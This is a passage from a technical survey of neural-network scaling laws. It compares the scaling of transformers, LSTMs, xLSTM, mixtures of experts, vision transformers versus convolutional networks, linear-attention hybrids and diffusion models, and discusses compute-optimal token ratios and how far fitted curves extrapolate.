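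A bottleneck might also explain why the two studies of symmetry disagree. Each layer of a message-passing network passes information only between neighbours. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the unconstrained network got worse with more layers, while the equivariant ones kept improving up to a depth of 12 to 16. The unconstrained network may therefore have been unable to combine information from distant atoms, however wide it became. Brehmer and colleagues' models were both transformers with attention across the whole scene, so neither had this limit.

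This explanation fits the pattern, but these experiments were not designed to test it, and some evidence goes against it. The quasi-LSTM of Stanić and colleagues also has a small state, yet it improved faster with compute than their transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained on short sequences, which give an LSTM relatively little to remember.

Unequal tuning could produce the same pattern without any real difference in exponents. Suppose an architecture's true exponent is a, but its settings get worse with scale, making its reducible loss too high by a factor that grows as C^δ. The fitted exponent is then a − δ. A δ of 0.026 would account for the whole difference between the LSTM and the transformer. With that δ, the factor would grow by only about 6% over a tenfold increase in compute, which is roughly the range of the LSTM fit.

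A narrow range of compute can just as easily hide a real difference in exponents. Brehmer and colleagues found the two compute exponents compatible, but their intervals include ratios of up to about 1.3, almost as large as the ratio of 1.4 reported between the transformer and the LSTM on text.

One way to test the bottleneck explanation is to enlarge the LSTM's state, keep the rest of the network as similar as possible, and tune the learning rate separately at every size. If the state is the bottleneck, the curve should become steeper as the state grows. If the original LSTM's curve becomes steeper with better tuning alone, at least part of the reported difference in exponents came from the training recipe.

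## Does each architecture need its own ratio of parameters to tokens?

Yes, although using the wrong ratio matters little for some pairs of architectures and a lot for others. The best number of training tokens per parameter can differ between architectures, just as the best learning rate can. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues found best for transformers. A new architecture trained at this ratio may have a higher loss than it could reach with the same compute, while the transformer achieves its best loss, and the comparison then favours the transformer.

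### The penalty for a borrowed ratio

With 10^20 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, C ≈ 6ND gives a model with 0.91 billion parameters trained on 18 billion tokens. Suppose that a transformer reaches its lowest loss, 2.60, at exactly this size, and that a hypothetical challenger reaches 2.57 at some other size, N_Q. Near their minima, the two IsoFLOP profiles are parabolas in the logarithm of model size:

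transformer: L = 2.60 + 0.021·(log₂(N/0.91))²

challenger: L = 2.57 + 0.021·(log₂(N/N_Q))²

N is in billions. The factor 0.021, which sets the curvature, comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' loss surface at this budget.

| Challenger's best tokens per parameter | Challenger's best size | Its loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Apparent lead over the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 billion | 2.570 | 0.030 |
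| 80 | 0.46 billion | 2.591 | 0.009 |
| 320 | 0.23 billion | 2.654 | −0.054 |

The challenger's true lead is 0.030 in every row, so the transformer needs about 1.24 times as much compute to match it. In a test at 20 tokens per parameter, most of that lead disappears if the challenger's best ratio is 80, and the challenger looks clearly worse than the transformer if its best ratio is 320.

Small errors in the ratio have little effect on the loss. At fixed compute, a ratio that is wrong by a factor of four makes the model half or twice the optimal size and raises the loss by 0.02, about the variation between random seeds. An error of a factor of 16 raises the loss by 0.08, and making up for it would take about 1.8 times as much compute.

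A fixed ratio can also change the slope of a scaling curve. N and D then both grow as C^0.5, so the two terms of the loss surface fall as C^(−α/2) and C^(−β/2), and the slower one eventually dominates. On the true frontier the exponent is αβ/(α+β), which is larger unless α and β are equal. The physics models of Brehmer and colleagues are an extreme case. According to the fitted exponents, the best model size grows as C^0.29 for the standard transformer and as C^0.68 for the equivariant one. At any fixed ratio, the two models' compute exponents would eventually fall from 0.27 and 0.24 to about 0.19 and 0.17.

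### How researchers misjudged the transformer's ratio

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best size for a transformer grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found roughly C^0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the best model would be 29 times as large and trained on 3.5 times as much text under the first estimate, but ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text under the second.

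Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the discrepancy. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using more than 900 runs of models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They approximated the older setup and then corrected it step by step. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. They got similar exponents on a second dataset.

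| Setup | Exponent of best model size in compute | Best tokens per parameter at different budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's operations | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune optimizer settings for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

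The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to correct for a batch size that was too large for their small models.

Kaplan and colleagues did not count the operations of the output layer, which scores each token in the vocabulary. This omission underestimates compute by about 10% for Porian and colleagues' larger models, but by about 90% for their smallest.

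Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At low compute budgets, the best number of training tokens was close to or below the length of the warmup, so small models had to train on more tokens than they should have. The warmup mattered less at higher budgets, so the best number of tokens appeared to grow slowly with compute, which left most of the additional compute for larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model one warmup token per parameter.

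Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one of AdamW's averaging constants for each model size brought it to 0.50, even without decay, so the decay schedule can't be the main cause of the error. Porian and colleagues recovered the 0.5 exponent without training to convergence. This is evidence against the explanation in a 2026 survey, since *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the error to measuring models early in training instead of at convergence.

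Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how the two studies counted parameters. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameters in a transformer's layers grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding tables grow only in proportion to it. The total is then

N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where N excludes embeddings. For the models in the Chinchilla study, ω is about 47,500, so embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters and very little of a large one. Pearce and Song took the published loss surface, simulated training for 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, and left the embeddings out of both size and compute. The best size then grew as C^0.74, or as C^0.78 with the coefficients from the 2024 refit of that surface. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an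 exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

In Pearce and Song's account, counting explains nearly the whole gap between 0.5 and 0.73. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, it explains 0.13 of a 0.34 gap. The difference is probably due partly to model size. Pearce and Song's simulation includes models thousands of times smaller than any Porian and colleagues trained, and embeddings make up most of the parameters in models that small. Both groups conclude that learning-rate decay had little effect on the exponent.

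The corrected ratio seems fairly robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that it hardly depends on which interpretation of the Chinchilla models' parameter counts is used. Additive or systematic errors in the counts could still make the ratio appear to rise or fall with compute. Even for transformers, however, 20 tokens per parameter is only approximate. The loss surface of Hoffmann and colleagues gives about 40 at 10^20 FLOP.

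These mistakes can also distort a comparison of architectures. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning each model size separately lowered the loss considerably at small compute budgets but only slightly at large ones. So if an architecture's small models have unsuitable settings, its curve will be too steep, and it may seem to scale better than a well-tuned architecture.

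### xLSTM prefers larger models

Beck and colleagues built separate IsoFLOP profiles for xLSTM and the transformer at compute budgets (C) from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^20 FLOP. With a context of 8,192 tokens, the best model size grows as C^0.575 for the transformer and C^0.547 for xLSTM. The best number of training tokens grows as C^0.424 for the transformer and C^0.417 for xLSTM.

At 10^20 FLOP, these fits put the best transformer at 0.72 billion parameters and the best xLSTM at 1.06 billion, both trained on 17 to 18 billion tokens. That is about 25 tokens per parameter for the transformer and 16 for xLSTM. By these figures, the transformer uses about 7.8 operations per parameter per token and xLSTM about 5.5, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in size. The best xLSTM is 1.6 times as large as the best transformer at the smallest compute budget and 1.4 times at the largest, which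 is consistent with attention using a smaller share of the compute in wider transformers.

Using the transformer's ratio of 25 for xLSTM, instead of 16, would make the model about 20% too small but, with the curvature used above, would raise its loss by only 0.002. This small increase explains why Beck and colleagues could use the same preset ratios for both architectures in their main comparison and get the same ranking as from the IsoFLOP profiles.

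They repeated the IsoFLOP experiments at other context lengths. The last two columns below apply their fits at 10^20 FLOP.

| Architecture | Context (tokens) | Exponent for size | Exponent for tokens | Best size | Best number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,048 | 0.553 | 0.423 | 0.81 billion | 21 billion |
| Transformer | 8,192 | 0.577 | 0.422 | 0.72 billion | 18 billion |
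| Transformer | 16,384 | 0.569 | 0.432 | 0.61 billion | 15 billion |
| xLSTM | 2,048 | 0.555 | 0.403 | 1.11 billion | 16 billion |
| xLSTM | 8,192 | 0.541 | 0.429 | 1.05 billion | 18 billion |
| xLSTM | 16,384 | 0.566 | 0.385 | 1.05 billion | 17 billion |

As the context grows, attention takes more of the transformer's compute, and the best transformer for a given budget becomes about 25% smaller. The best number of tokens falls by about the same proportion, so the ratio stays close to 25 tokens per parameter. A transformer sized for a short context but trained at a long one would therefore be too large for its budget. The best xLSTM size and number of tokens hardly change. The exponents show no clear trend with context length, but Beck and colleagues fitted them to fewer profiles than their main exponents.

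Extrapolating these ratios to large models is risky. The main fits imply that the transformer's best ratio falls from 42 tokens per parameter at 100 million parameters to 6 at 175 billion, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found a roughly constant ratio. In an appendix, Beck and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to learning-rate decay. But their exponent of 0.575 is close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues measured before they tuned the optimizer for each size. The falling ratio therefore probably results from incomplete tuning, and it may affect both architectures.

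### Mixtures of experts need more text

For a mixture of experts, "parameters per token" is ambiguous because it can refer to the total parameters, which include every expert, or the active parameters, which are those the model uses on a given token. Training compute C is about 6 times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens.

Keeping the amount of training text fixed can make mixtures of experts look worse at scale. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark and colleagues (2022) varied model size and the number of experts but not the amount of text. They concluded that mixtures of experts are more efficient than dense models, which use every parameter on every token, only up to a certain size. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, by Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), disputed this. According to Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025)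 in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Krajewski's group attributed the apparent limit partly to the fixed number of tokens and partly to the fixed size of each expert. When Krajewski's group adjusted both, mixtures of experts did better than dense models at every compute budget.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a loss surface that covers dense models and mixtures of experts together. For X experts, N active parameters and D tokens, it has the form

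L = E + m(X)/N^μ(X) + n(X)/D^ν(X)

In this scaling law, the number of experts can change the coefficient and exponent of both the parameter term and the token term, but not the constant E. The law was fitted to more than 280 runs in which each token used one expert. With the number of experts fixed, the law is an ordinary loss surface, so the usual frontier formulas give the best model size and number of tokens. The table shows the best number of tokens divided by the best number of active parameters.

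| Compute (FLOP) | Dense model | 8 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 5.7 | 17 | 37 |
| 10^21 | 5.1 | 12 | 20 |
| 10^22 | 4.7 | 8 | 11 |

The dense ratios are far below 20 tokens per parameter, so the trend from left to right is more informative than the absolute values. With more experts, it makes sense to reduce the active parameters and use the saved compute to train on more text. At 10^20 FLOP, going from a dense model to 32 experts cuts the best active size from 1.7 billion to 0.67 billion parameters and raises the best amount of training text from 9.7 billion to 24.9 billion tokens.

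The direction of the trend depends on which parameters we count. If the experts replace feed-forward layers that hold two-thirds of a dense model's parameters, the 32-expert model has about 14.5 billion parameters in total. It is trained on 1.7 tokens per total parameter, fewer than the dense model.

Using the dense model's ratio of parameters to tokens would hurt the 32-expert model more than it hurts xLSTM. At 10^20 FLOP, the 32-expert model would have 2.5 times its best number of active parameters, which would raise its loss by about 0.04 if the curvature is similar to the transformer's. Offsetting that increase would take roughly 1.3 times as much compute.

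At Ant Group, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, also found that mixtures of experts need more text than dense models. Their mixture activated four of 64 experts for each token, plus one expert that processed every token. By their fits, the optimal mixture at 10^20 FLOP uses about 35% less compute per token than the optimal dense model and trains on 1.5 times as many tokens. That ratio of tokens rises to 1.8 at 10^22 FLOP, whereas in the results of Ludziejewski and colleagues it falls from 2.6 to 1.5 over the same range for a 32-expert model. Both figures at 10^22 are extrapolations.

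Sparsity is roughly the share of a model's parameters that are inactive on each token. Abnar and colleagues varied sparsity as well as model size in their IsoFLOP profiles. At every compute budget they tested, higher sparsity increased the best total size, reduced the best active size and lowered the loss. As long as the total size was free to grow, they found no point at which more sparsity raised the loss.

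At a fixed total size, the loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, which was higher for larger models. The paper contradicts itself on whether the best sparsity rises or falls with the compute budget. The memory calculations of Ludziejewski and colleagues suggest that it falls. If the model has to fit into 24 gigabytes, the best choice under their formula is 16 experts at 10^21 FLOP, four at 10^22, and a dense model at 10^23. This makes sense, because a small model with a large budget can only use more compute per token by activating more of its parameters.

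Hardware also limits how sparse a model should be. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha of Amazon, 2026) found that at a fixed number of operations, predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in the study's range, which left 98.5% of their parameters inactive. But very sparse models use the chips less efficiently, partly because the chips have to exchange more data. For five days of training on four servers, the best model was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's.

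### Training past the compute-optimal point

The compute-optimal ratio minimizes loss for a given training budget and ignores the compute needed to use the model afterwards. If a model with N parameters trains on D tokens and later processes D_use tokens, the total compute is about

6ND + 2N·D_use

The second term favours smaller models. At 10^22 FLOP, the loss surface of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a best size of 5.2 billion parameters. A model half as large can reach the same loss with 2.4 times as many tokens, which takes about 21% more training compute. But it needs half as many operations per token, so it uses less compute in total once it has processed more than about 400 billion tokens in use. Developers therefore often train smaller models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, a practice researchers call overtraining.

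Overtraining can change the size of an architecture's lead, and sometimes the ranking. Mixtures of experts should benefit, since Ludziejewski and colleagues note that the advantage of these models at a given active size grows with the amount of text. Olmo Hybrid should lose some of its advantage over the transformer, because it is mostly better at learning from limited text.

Tian and colleagues compared their mixture of experts with a dense model in this range. They trained both on a trillion tokens, three to four times the compute-optimal number for each model's budget according to their fits. The mixture had 0.85 billion active parameters and the dense model had 6.1 billion, but the mixture reached a lower training loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence of the mixture's advantage when both models are overtrained, though it does not measure the gap at the compute-optimal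 point.

The number of active parameters doesn't fully measure what a model can do in use. Abnar and colleagues found that at equal pre-training loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they use less compute per token. On most of the other tasks tested, models with the same loss performed about equally well.

Compute-optimal xLSTM models are larger than compute-optimal transformers, which offsets some of xLSTM's speed advantage. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, Beck and colleagues measured a 30 to 50% shorter wait for the first generated token than with a transformer of the same size. At that context length and 10^20 FLOP, however, the best xLSTM is 1.7 times as large as the best transformer. If the wait grows in proportion to size, these two models would take about equally long. xLSTM would still have an advantage in generating long texts, because its time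 per token doesn't grow with the context.

A curve fitted only to compute-optimal runs is a poor predictor of how overtrained models will rank. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested such fits on runs with other ratios. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 78% of the variation in loss among those runs, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula explained 50%. Architectures often differ in loss by only a few hundredths, so a researcher who wants to rank overtrained models should include runs at the ratios developers would use.

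## When does an advantage at small scale disappear or reverse?

An early advantage usually disappears either because it depends on a shortage that ends at larger scale, such as a lack of data, or because the small-scale tests don't measure the ability that the new design weakens. A fitted curve can show signs of the first problem if the training runs vary the scarce resource, but a loss curve shows almost no sign of the second.

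Only a few runs show the small early leads of the Evolved Transformer and of LSTMs on speech. Better-documented cases come from image recognition, a company that adopted linear attention and then dropped it, and training on repeated text.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Before 2020, the standard network for images was the convolutional network. Its layers slide small filters across the picture, so each output depends only on nearby pixels, and a pattern is treated the same way wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) dropped most of these built-in assumptions. Its vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the sequence of vectors to an ordinary transformer. The network has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours.

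"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compares vision transformers with convolutional networks trained on random subsets of JFT, a Google collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a small vision transformer did much worse than ResNet-50, a convolutional network that runs slightly slower. With 90 million or more, the vision transformer did better. The same reversal occurred with a larger pair of networks.

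The crossing point depends partly on the training settings. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same settings for every subset and added no extra regularization on the small ones. Vision transformers overfit more than convolutional networks with similar computational requirements, so better settings might have reduced the number of images they needed to catch up.

With the full 303 million images, the vision transformer stays ahead of the ResNet as compute grows. The ResNet needed 1.7 times as much compute to reach about 80.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and 2.1 times as much to reach about 87%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put the transformer's compute advantage, averaged over five test sets, at two to four times. Convolutional networks win when data are scarce, but this would not show up in a compute curve measured on plentiful data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues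 observed the reversal by varying the amount of data, and did not predict it from a fitted curve.

One advantage in the same experiments could have been predicted from a scaling curve. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained hybrids in which a convolutional network processes the image first and passes its output to a transformer. Interpolating between the results for their pure vision transformers gives the compute multiplier at each hybrid's accuracy.

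| Hybrid's compute (FLOP) | ImageNet accuracy | Compute a pure transformer needs (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^20 | 84.9% | 2.9 × 10^20 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 × 10^20 | 85.7% | 5.0 × 10^20 | 2.0 |
| 8.6 × 10^20 | 86.6% | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.2 |
| 1.7 × 10^21 | 87.1% | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.9 |

On logarithmic axes, a line through the first two multipliers reaches 1 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The hybrid's lead ended at about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Someone with only the smaller models could have predicted roughly where the advantage would end, although two points are too few to rely on.

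### The return of convolutional networks

The convolutional networks in that comparison were modified versions of ResNet, a design from 2015. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) added several newer design choices to a purely convolutional network and found that it competed well with leading vision transformers. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether convolutional networks also keep up with vision transformers when training budgets are very large.

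The researchers trained networks from the NFNet family, a convolutional design from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images. Training budgets ranged from 400 to 110,000 core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They tuned the learning rate separately for each training length. Held-out loss against training budget followed a straight line on logarithmic axes. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and compared them with published results for vision transformers.

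| Model | Type | Estimated pre-training (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that no strong evidence shows pre-trained vision transformers beating pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair comparison. Their result refutes the idea that convolutional networks stop improving at this scale, but it is weaker evidence that the two architectures are equally efficient. ViT-G/14 used 2.3 times as much compute as ViT-g/14 and gained only 0.25 percentage points. A twofold difference in efficiency would therefore change accuracy by only about 0.2 points, which a comparison between separately trained models could easily miss.

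The comparison also depends on the hardware. NFNets run especially well on TPU-v4 chips. Smith and colleagues estimate that the largest NFNet would need about 250,000 core hours on the older TPU-v3 (the paper prints "250", evidently a typo), compared with published figures of 210,000 for ViT-g/14 and 230,000 for SoViT-400m/14. The transformers also trained on an earlier version of the dataset, with about 3 billion images.

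A curve fitted to ResNets could not have predicted this result, because the newer convolutional networks have a different architecture and training recipe. Smith and colleagues also didn't fit a matching curve for vision transformers, so their data can't show whether a gap between the two would reappear at larger budgets.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The AI developer MiniMax based its decision to use linear attention partly on scaling curves. *MiniMax-01* fitted training loss for models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters:

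full attention: L = 3.71·C^(−0.0798)

hybrid: L = 3.48·C^(−0.0763)

The hybrid had one full-attention layer for every seven layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. The full-attention curve is identical to the one Shen and colleagues published for LLaMA, so the two reports probably share training runs and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The two curves cross only near 10^28 FLOP if C is in units of about 10^20 FLOP, as it seems to be in the work by Shen and colleagues. The hybrid also did better on benchmarks. In a mixture of experts with 5 billion active parameters, it raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 28.2 to 32.2. MMLU barely changed, at 49.3 with full attention and 49.5 with the hybrid. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were only 4.6 and 6.8, so models of this size could show little about long reasoning.

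*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model with the same seven-to-one design and 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active. Its successor, M2, went back to full attention in every layer. Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, and MiniMax (2025) posted a version of the account on Hugging Face in October 2025.

According to Sun, small hybrids matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several pieces of information in sequence. The team designed proxy tests for the weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. However, Sun did not know whether success on those tests would carry over to real tasks at a still larger scale.

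This problem would probably not have shown up in a loss curve. M2 has 9.8 billion active parameters and trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. At that budget, the fitted curves still put the hybrid's loss about 0.05 lower. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on multi-step reasoning and the hybrid's loss is 1.0 higher on those tokens. Its average loss would rise by only 0.001, even though the model might fail at tasks users care about.

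MiniMax has not published scores that show the size of the deficit. A later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), repeats the explanation but gives numbers only for a different design, which replaces some of the full attention with sliding-window attention. The results after pre-training show how standard benchmarks can miss a weakness.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
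|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER CWE, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER CWE, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, a translation test that relies on material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

These hybrids started as full-attention models and adapted to sliding windows during further pre-training. Sun reports that attention patterns used for retrieval form early and that later training can hardly change them. A hybrid trained from the start might therefore do better than those in the table.

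Quality was only one reason for MiniMax's decision. Sun writes that linear attention is also more sensitive to low numerical precision, and that the software for serving such models is less mature. Other developers chose differently. *When Architecture Becomes Infrastructure* (Yin, 2026) lists several large linear hybrids from early 2026, including a trillion-parameter model from Ant Group with the same seven-to-one ratio. MiniMax's experience shows that a hybrid can have a hidden weakness at scale, but not that every hybrid does.

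MiniMax's next model, M3, tries to save compute with sparse attention instead. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small scoring network chooses 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and the model applies ordinary attention to those blocks. Unlike linear attention, this method keeps every earlier token available for selection. For a 109-billion-parameter model, Lai and colleagues report results on par with full attention and 28.4 times less attention compute per token at a context of one million tokens. The claim that quality matches full attention rests on benchmark scores, the same kind of evidence that had favoured the linear hybrid.

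### Diffusion and repeated text

Diffusion and next-token prediction are training objectives rather than architectures, but comparing them provides a good example of a measured crossover. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same transformer for both methods, changing only which positions it can attend to and which tokens it has to predict. The next-token model attends only to the text so far, while the diffusion model attends to text on both sides of each masked token.

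Prabhudesai and colleagues account for repeated text by replacing the number of training tokens in the loss surface with a smaller, effective number:

D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(P−1)/R))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, P is the number of passes over them, and R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. R is about 15 for next-token models in earlier work and about 500 for diffusion models in the new fits. D′ cannot exceed (1 + R)·U, however long training lasts. The table applies the formula to 100 million unique tokens.

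| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Effective tokens, next-token model | Effective tokens, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| 4 | 0.4 billion | 0.37 billion | 0.40 billion |
| 50 | 5 billion | 1.5 billion | 4.8 billion |
| 500 | 50 billion | 1.6 billion | 32 billion |

After 50 passes over the data, more repetition barely improves the next-token model, while the diffusion model still benefits from most of it. In the experiments with 100 million unique tokens, the best next-token model was trained for 50 passes and the best diffusion model for 500.

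The critical compute, at which diffusion catches up, grows as U^2.174, where U is the number of unique tokens, so ten times as much unique text raises it about 150 times. The compute needed to train on the text once grows almost as fast. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass takes 6 × (U/20) × U = 0.3·U² FLOP. The critical compute is therefore a fairly stable multiple of the single-pass compute, and that multiple grows only as U^0.174, or by a factor of 1.5 for ten times as much text. This assumes the fit holds beyond the small datasets used to make it.

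Curves fitted to fresh text would not have predicted the crossover. The earlier studies that favoured next-token models increased unique text and compute together. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that this makes it impossible to tell whether diffusion needs more compute or more data. When they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the number of passes over it, the reversal appeared.

The exact crossing point is open to doubt. Prabhudesai and colleagues used one recipe for all their models, from 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They note that it may favour next-token models, because earlier researchers had tuned it for them. But they used only one setting for weight decay, which limits overfitting by keeping parameters small, so their results don't show how well next-token models would do with stronger measures against overfitting. They attribute diffusion's advantage to practice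 at predicting tokens in many different orders. If that is right, varying the training text for next-token models in a similar way might close part of the gap.

Practical results are also less favourable to diffusion than the experiments. Yin wrote in June 2026 that pure diffusion models still clearly trailed next-token models on reasoning benchmarks and came close only on tasks such as code generation. The two sets of results are consistent, because a developer with plenty of fresh text may never reach the critical compute.

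### What causes a reversal?

Built-in assumptions help a network learn from few examples, but they can limit it when examples are plentiful. In the loss surface, such an assumption would lower the data coefficient B and might raise the irreducible loss E. Suppose it lowers B from 410 to 350 and raises E by 0.05, the data exponent is 0.28 for both networks, and model size limits neither. The network with the assumption then has a loss 0.13 lower at 10^9 training examples and 0.05 lower at 10^10. The losses are equal at 10^11, and at 10^12 the network with the assumption has a loss 0.02 higher. If both networks are fitted with the same E and exponent, the fit would not show this reversal, because it would predict a lead that shrinks but never ends.

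Dosovitskiy and colleagues found direct evidence that data can replace a built-in assumption. In a test with few labelled examples, their vision transformer scored 61.4% with no information about patch positions and 64.2% when it learned a vector for each position in the sequence. The learned vectors already reflected the image's rows and columns, and giving the model the two-dimensional layout did not improve the score further (64.0%).

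The evidence that convolution becomes a handicap with plentiful data is much weaker. ResNets levelled off earlier than vision transformers, but NFNets, which are also convolutional, kept improving when trained on 4 billion images. The ResNet plateau may therefore have come from other design features or from the training recipe.

**Fixed capacity** can also turn an early advantage into a weakness, because tests on short tasks may never fill the fixed-size state of a linear attention layer. *MiniMax-01* argued that Lightning Attention has a larger state than full attention and that this explains the hybrid's good retrieval. But that comparison counts only the running total in full attention and omits the keys and values that full attention stores for every earlier token, which grow with the text. The Performer also fell behind as models grew, but its context length stayed the same, so a longer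 context can't be the cause.

Instability is harder to predict from small runs, because extrapolating a fitted curve means assuming that larger runs will train equally well. *MiniMax-M1* reports that gradients exploded when the developers lengthened the context too quickly. They attribute this to Lightning Attention layers that forget at different rates, and they solved the problem by extending the context in four stages.

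They also found that the model assigned different probabilities to the same tokens during training and during text generation, which stopped reinforcement learning from making progress. Smaller models with ordinary attention and no mixture of experts had not shown this problem. The error came mainly from the output layer, and using higher precision in that layer fixed it. Because the models differed in size, attention type and use of experts, the failure can't be attributed to linear attention alone.

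Software faults can also look like a scaling limit. The curve for the largest NFNet was uneven, and Smith and colleagues suspect the cause was their data loader, which could skip some images when a run restarted. Long runs are more likely to restart, so such a fault can make a large model perform worse than its architecture allows.

A reversal may also reflect a baseline whose settings suit only one scale. In short training runs, the best learning rate was about the same for all NFNets, but it fell as training got longer, and fell faster for larger models. Reusing a rate tuned on a small NFNet in a short run would therefore flatten the NFNet scaling curve, and a competing architecture could appear to overtake NFNets at scale. Retuning both architectures at the largest size the compute budget allows and at a much smaller size would show whether the curves still cross.

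## How far beyond the data can a fitted curve be trusted?

A well-fitted curve can predict the loss of one architecture to within 1 or 2% at several hundred times the compute of the runs used to fit it. This is often too imprecise to rank two architectures, because their losses may differ by no more than that.

### A test on finished models

Merrill and colleagues fitted their curves to models of up to about 1 billion parameters, then compared the predictions with three much larger models.

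| Model | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Observed loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 7 billion parameters | About 250 times | 2.16 | 2.17 | 0.28% |
| Hybrid, 7 billion parameters | About 240 times | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.28% |
| Transformer, 32 billion parameters | About 1,100 times | 2.05 | 2.02 | 1.69% |

These are good forecasts of loss. But the observed losses of the two 7-billion-parameter models differ by only about 1.4%, so the forecast error at 32 billion parameters is larger than the difference in loss between the architectures.

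Errors shared by both architectures may cancel out in a comparison. If the large runs had a better learning-rate schedule than the small ones, for instance, both architectures would do better than predicted, but their predicted ranking could still be right. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) acknowledge in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that the error of a single curve may therefore overstate the error in a comparison.

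For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the predicted loss was about 0.006 too low for the transformer and 0.006 too high for the hybrid. These errors added up, making the predicted gap 0.012 too small, when the observed gap was only about 0.03. In the larger check runs by Wang and colleagues, the hybrid also did better than its curve predicted and the transformer did worse, so the fits understated the hybrid's lead in both studies.

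Training data may explain part of the prediction error in the Olmo pair, because the 7-billion-parameter transformer was trained on an older data mixture than the hybrid and the fitted runs. If the older mixture is worse, that transformer's loss would lie above its curve regardless of architecture. Both large models trained on the newer mixture did better than predicted, which is compatible with an error shared by the two architectures' curves. But one is a hybrid and the other is a transformer more than four times as large, so they can't show how much of that error would cancel in a comparison at equal size.

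Tests in other settings had mixed results. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a loss surface to particle-physics models at 136 combinations of size and compute, then predicted five runs with up to 113 times the compute. The mean error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

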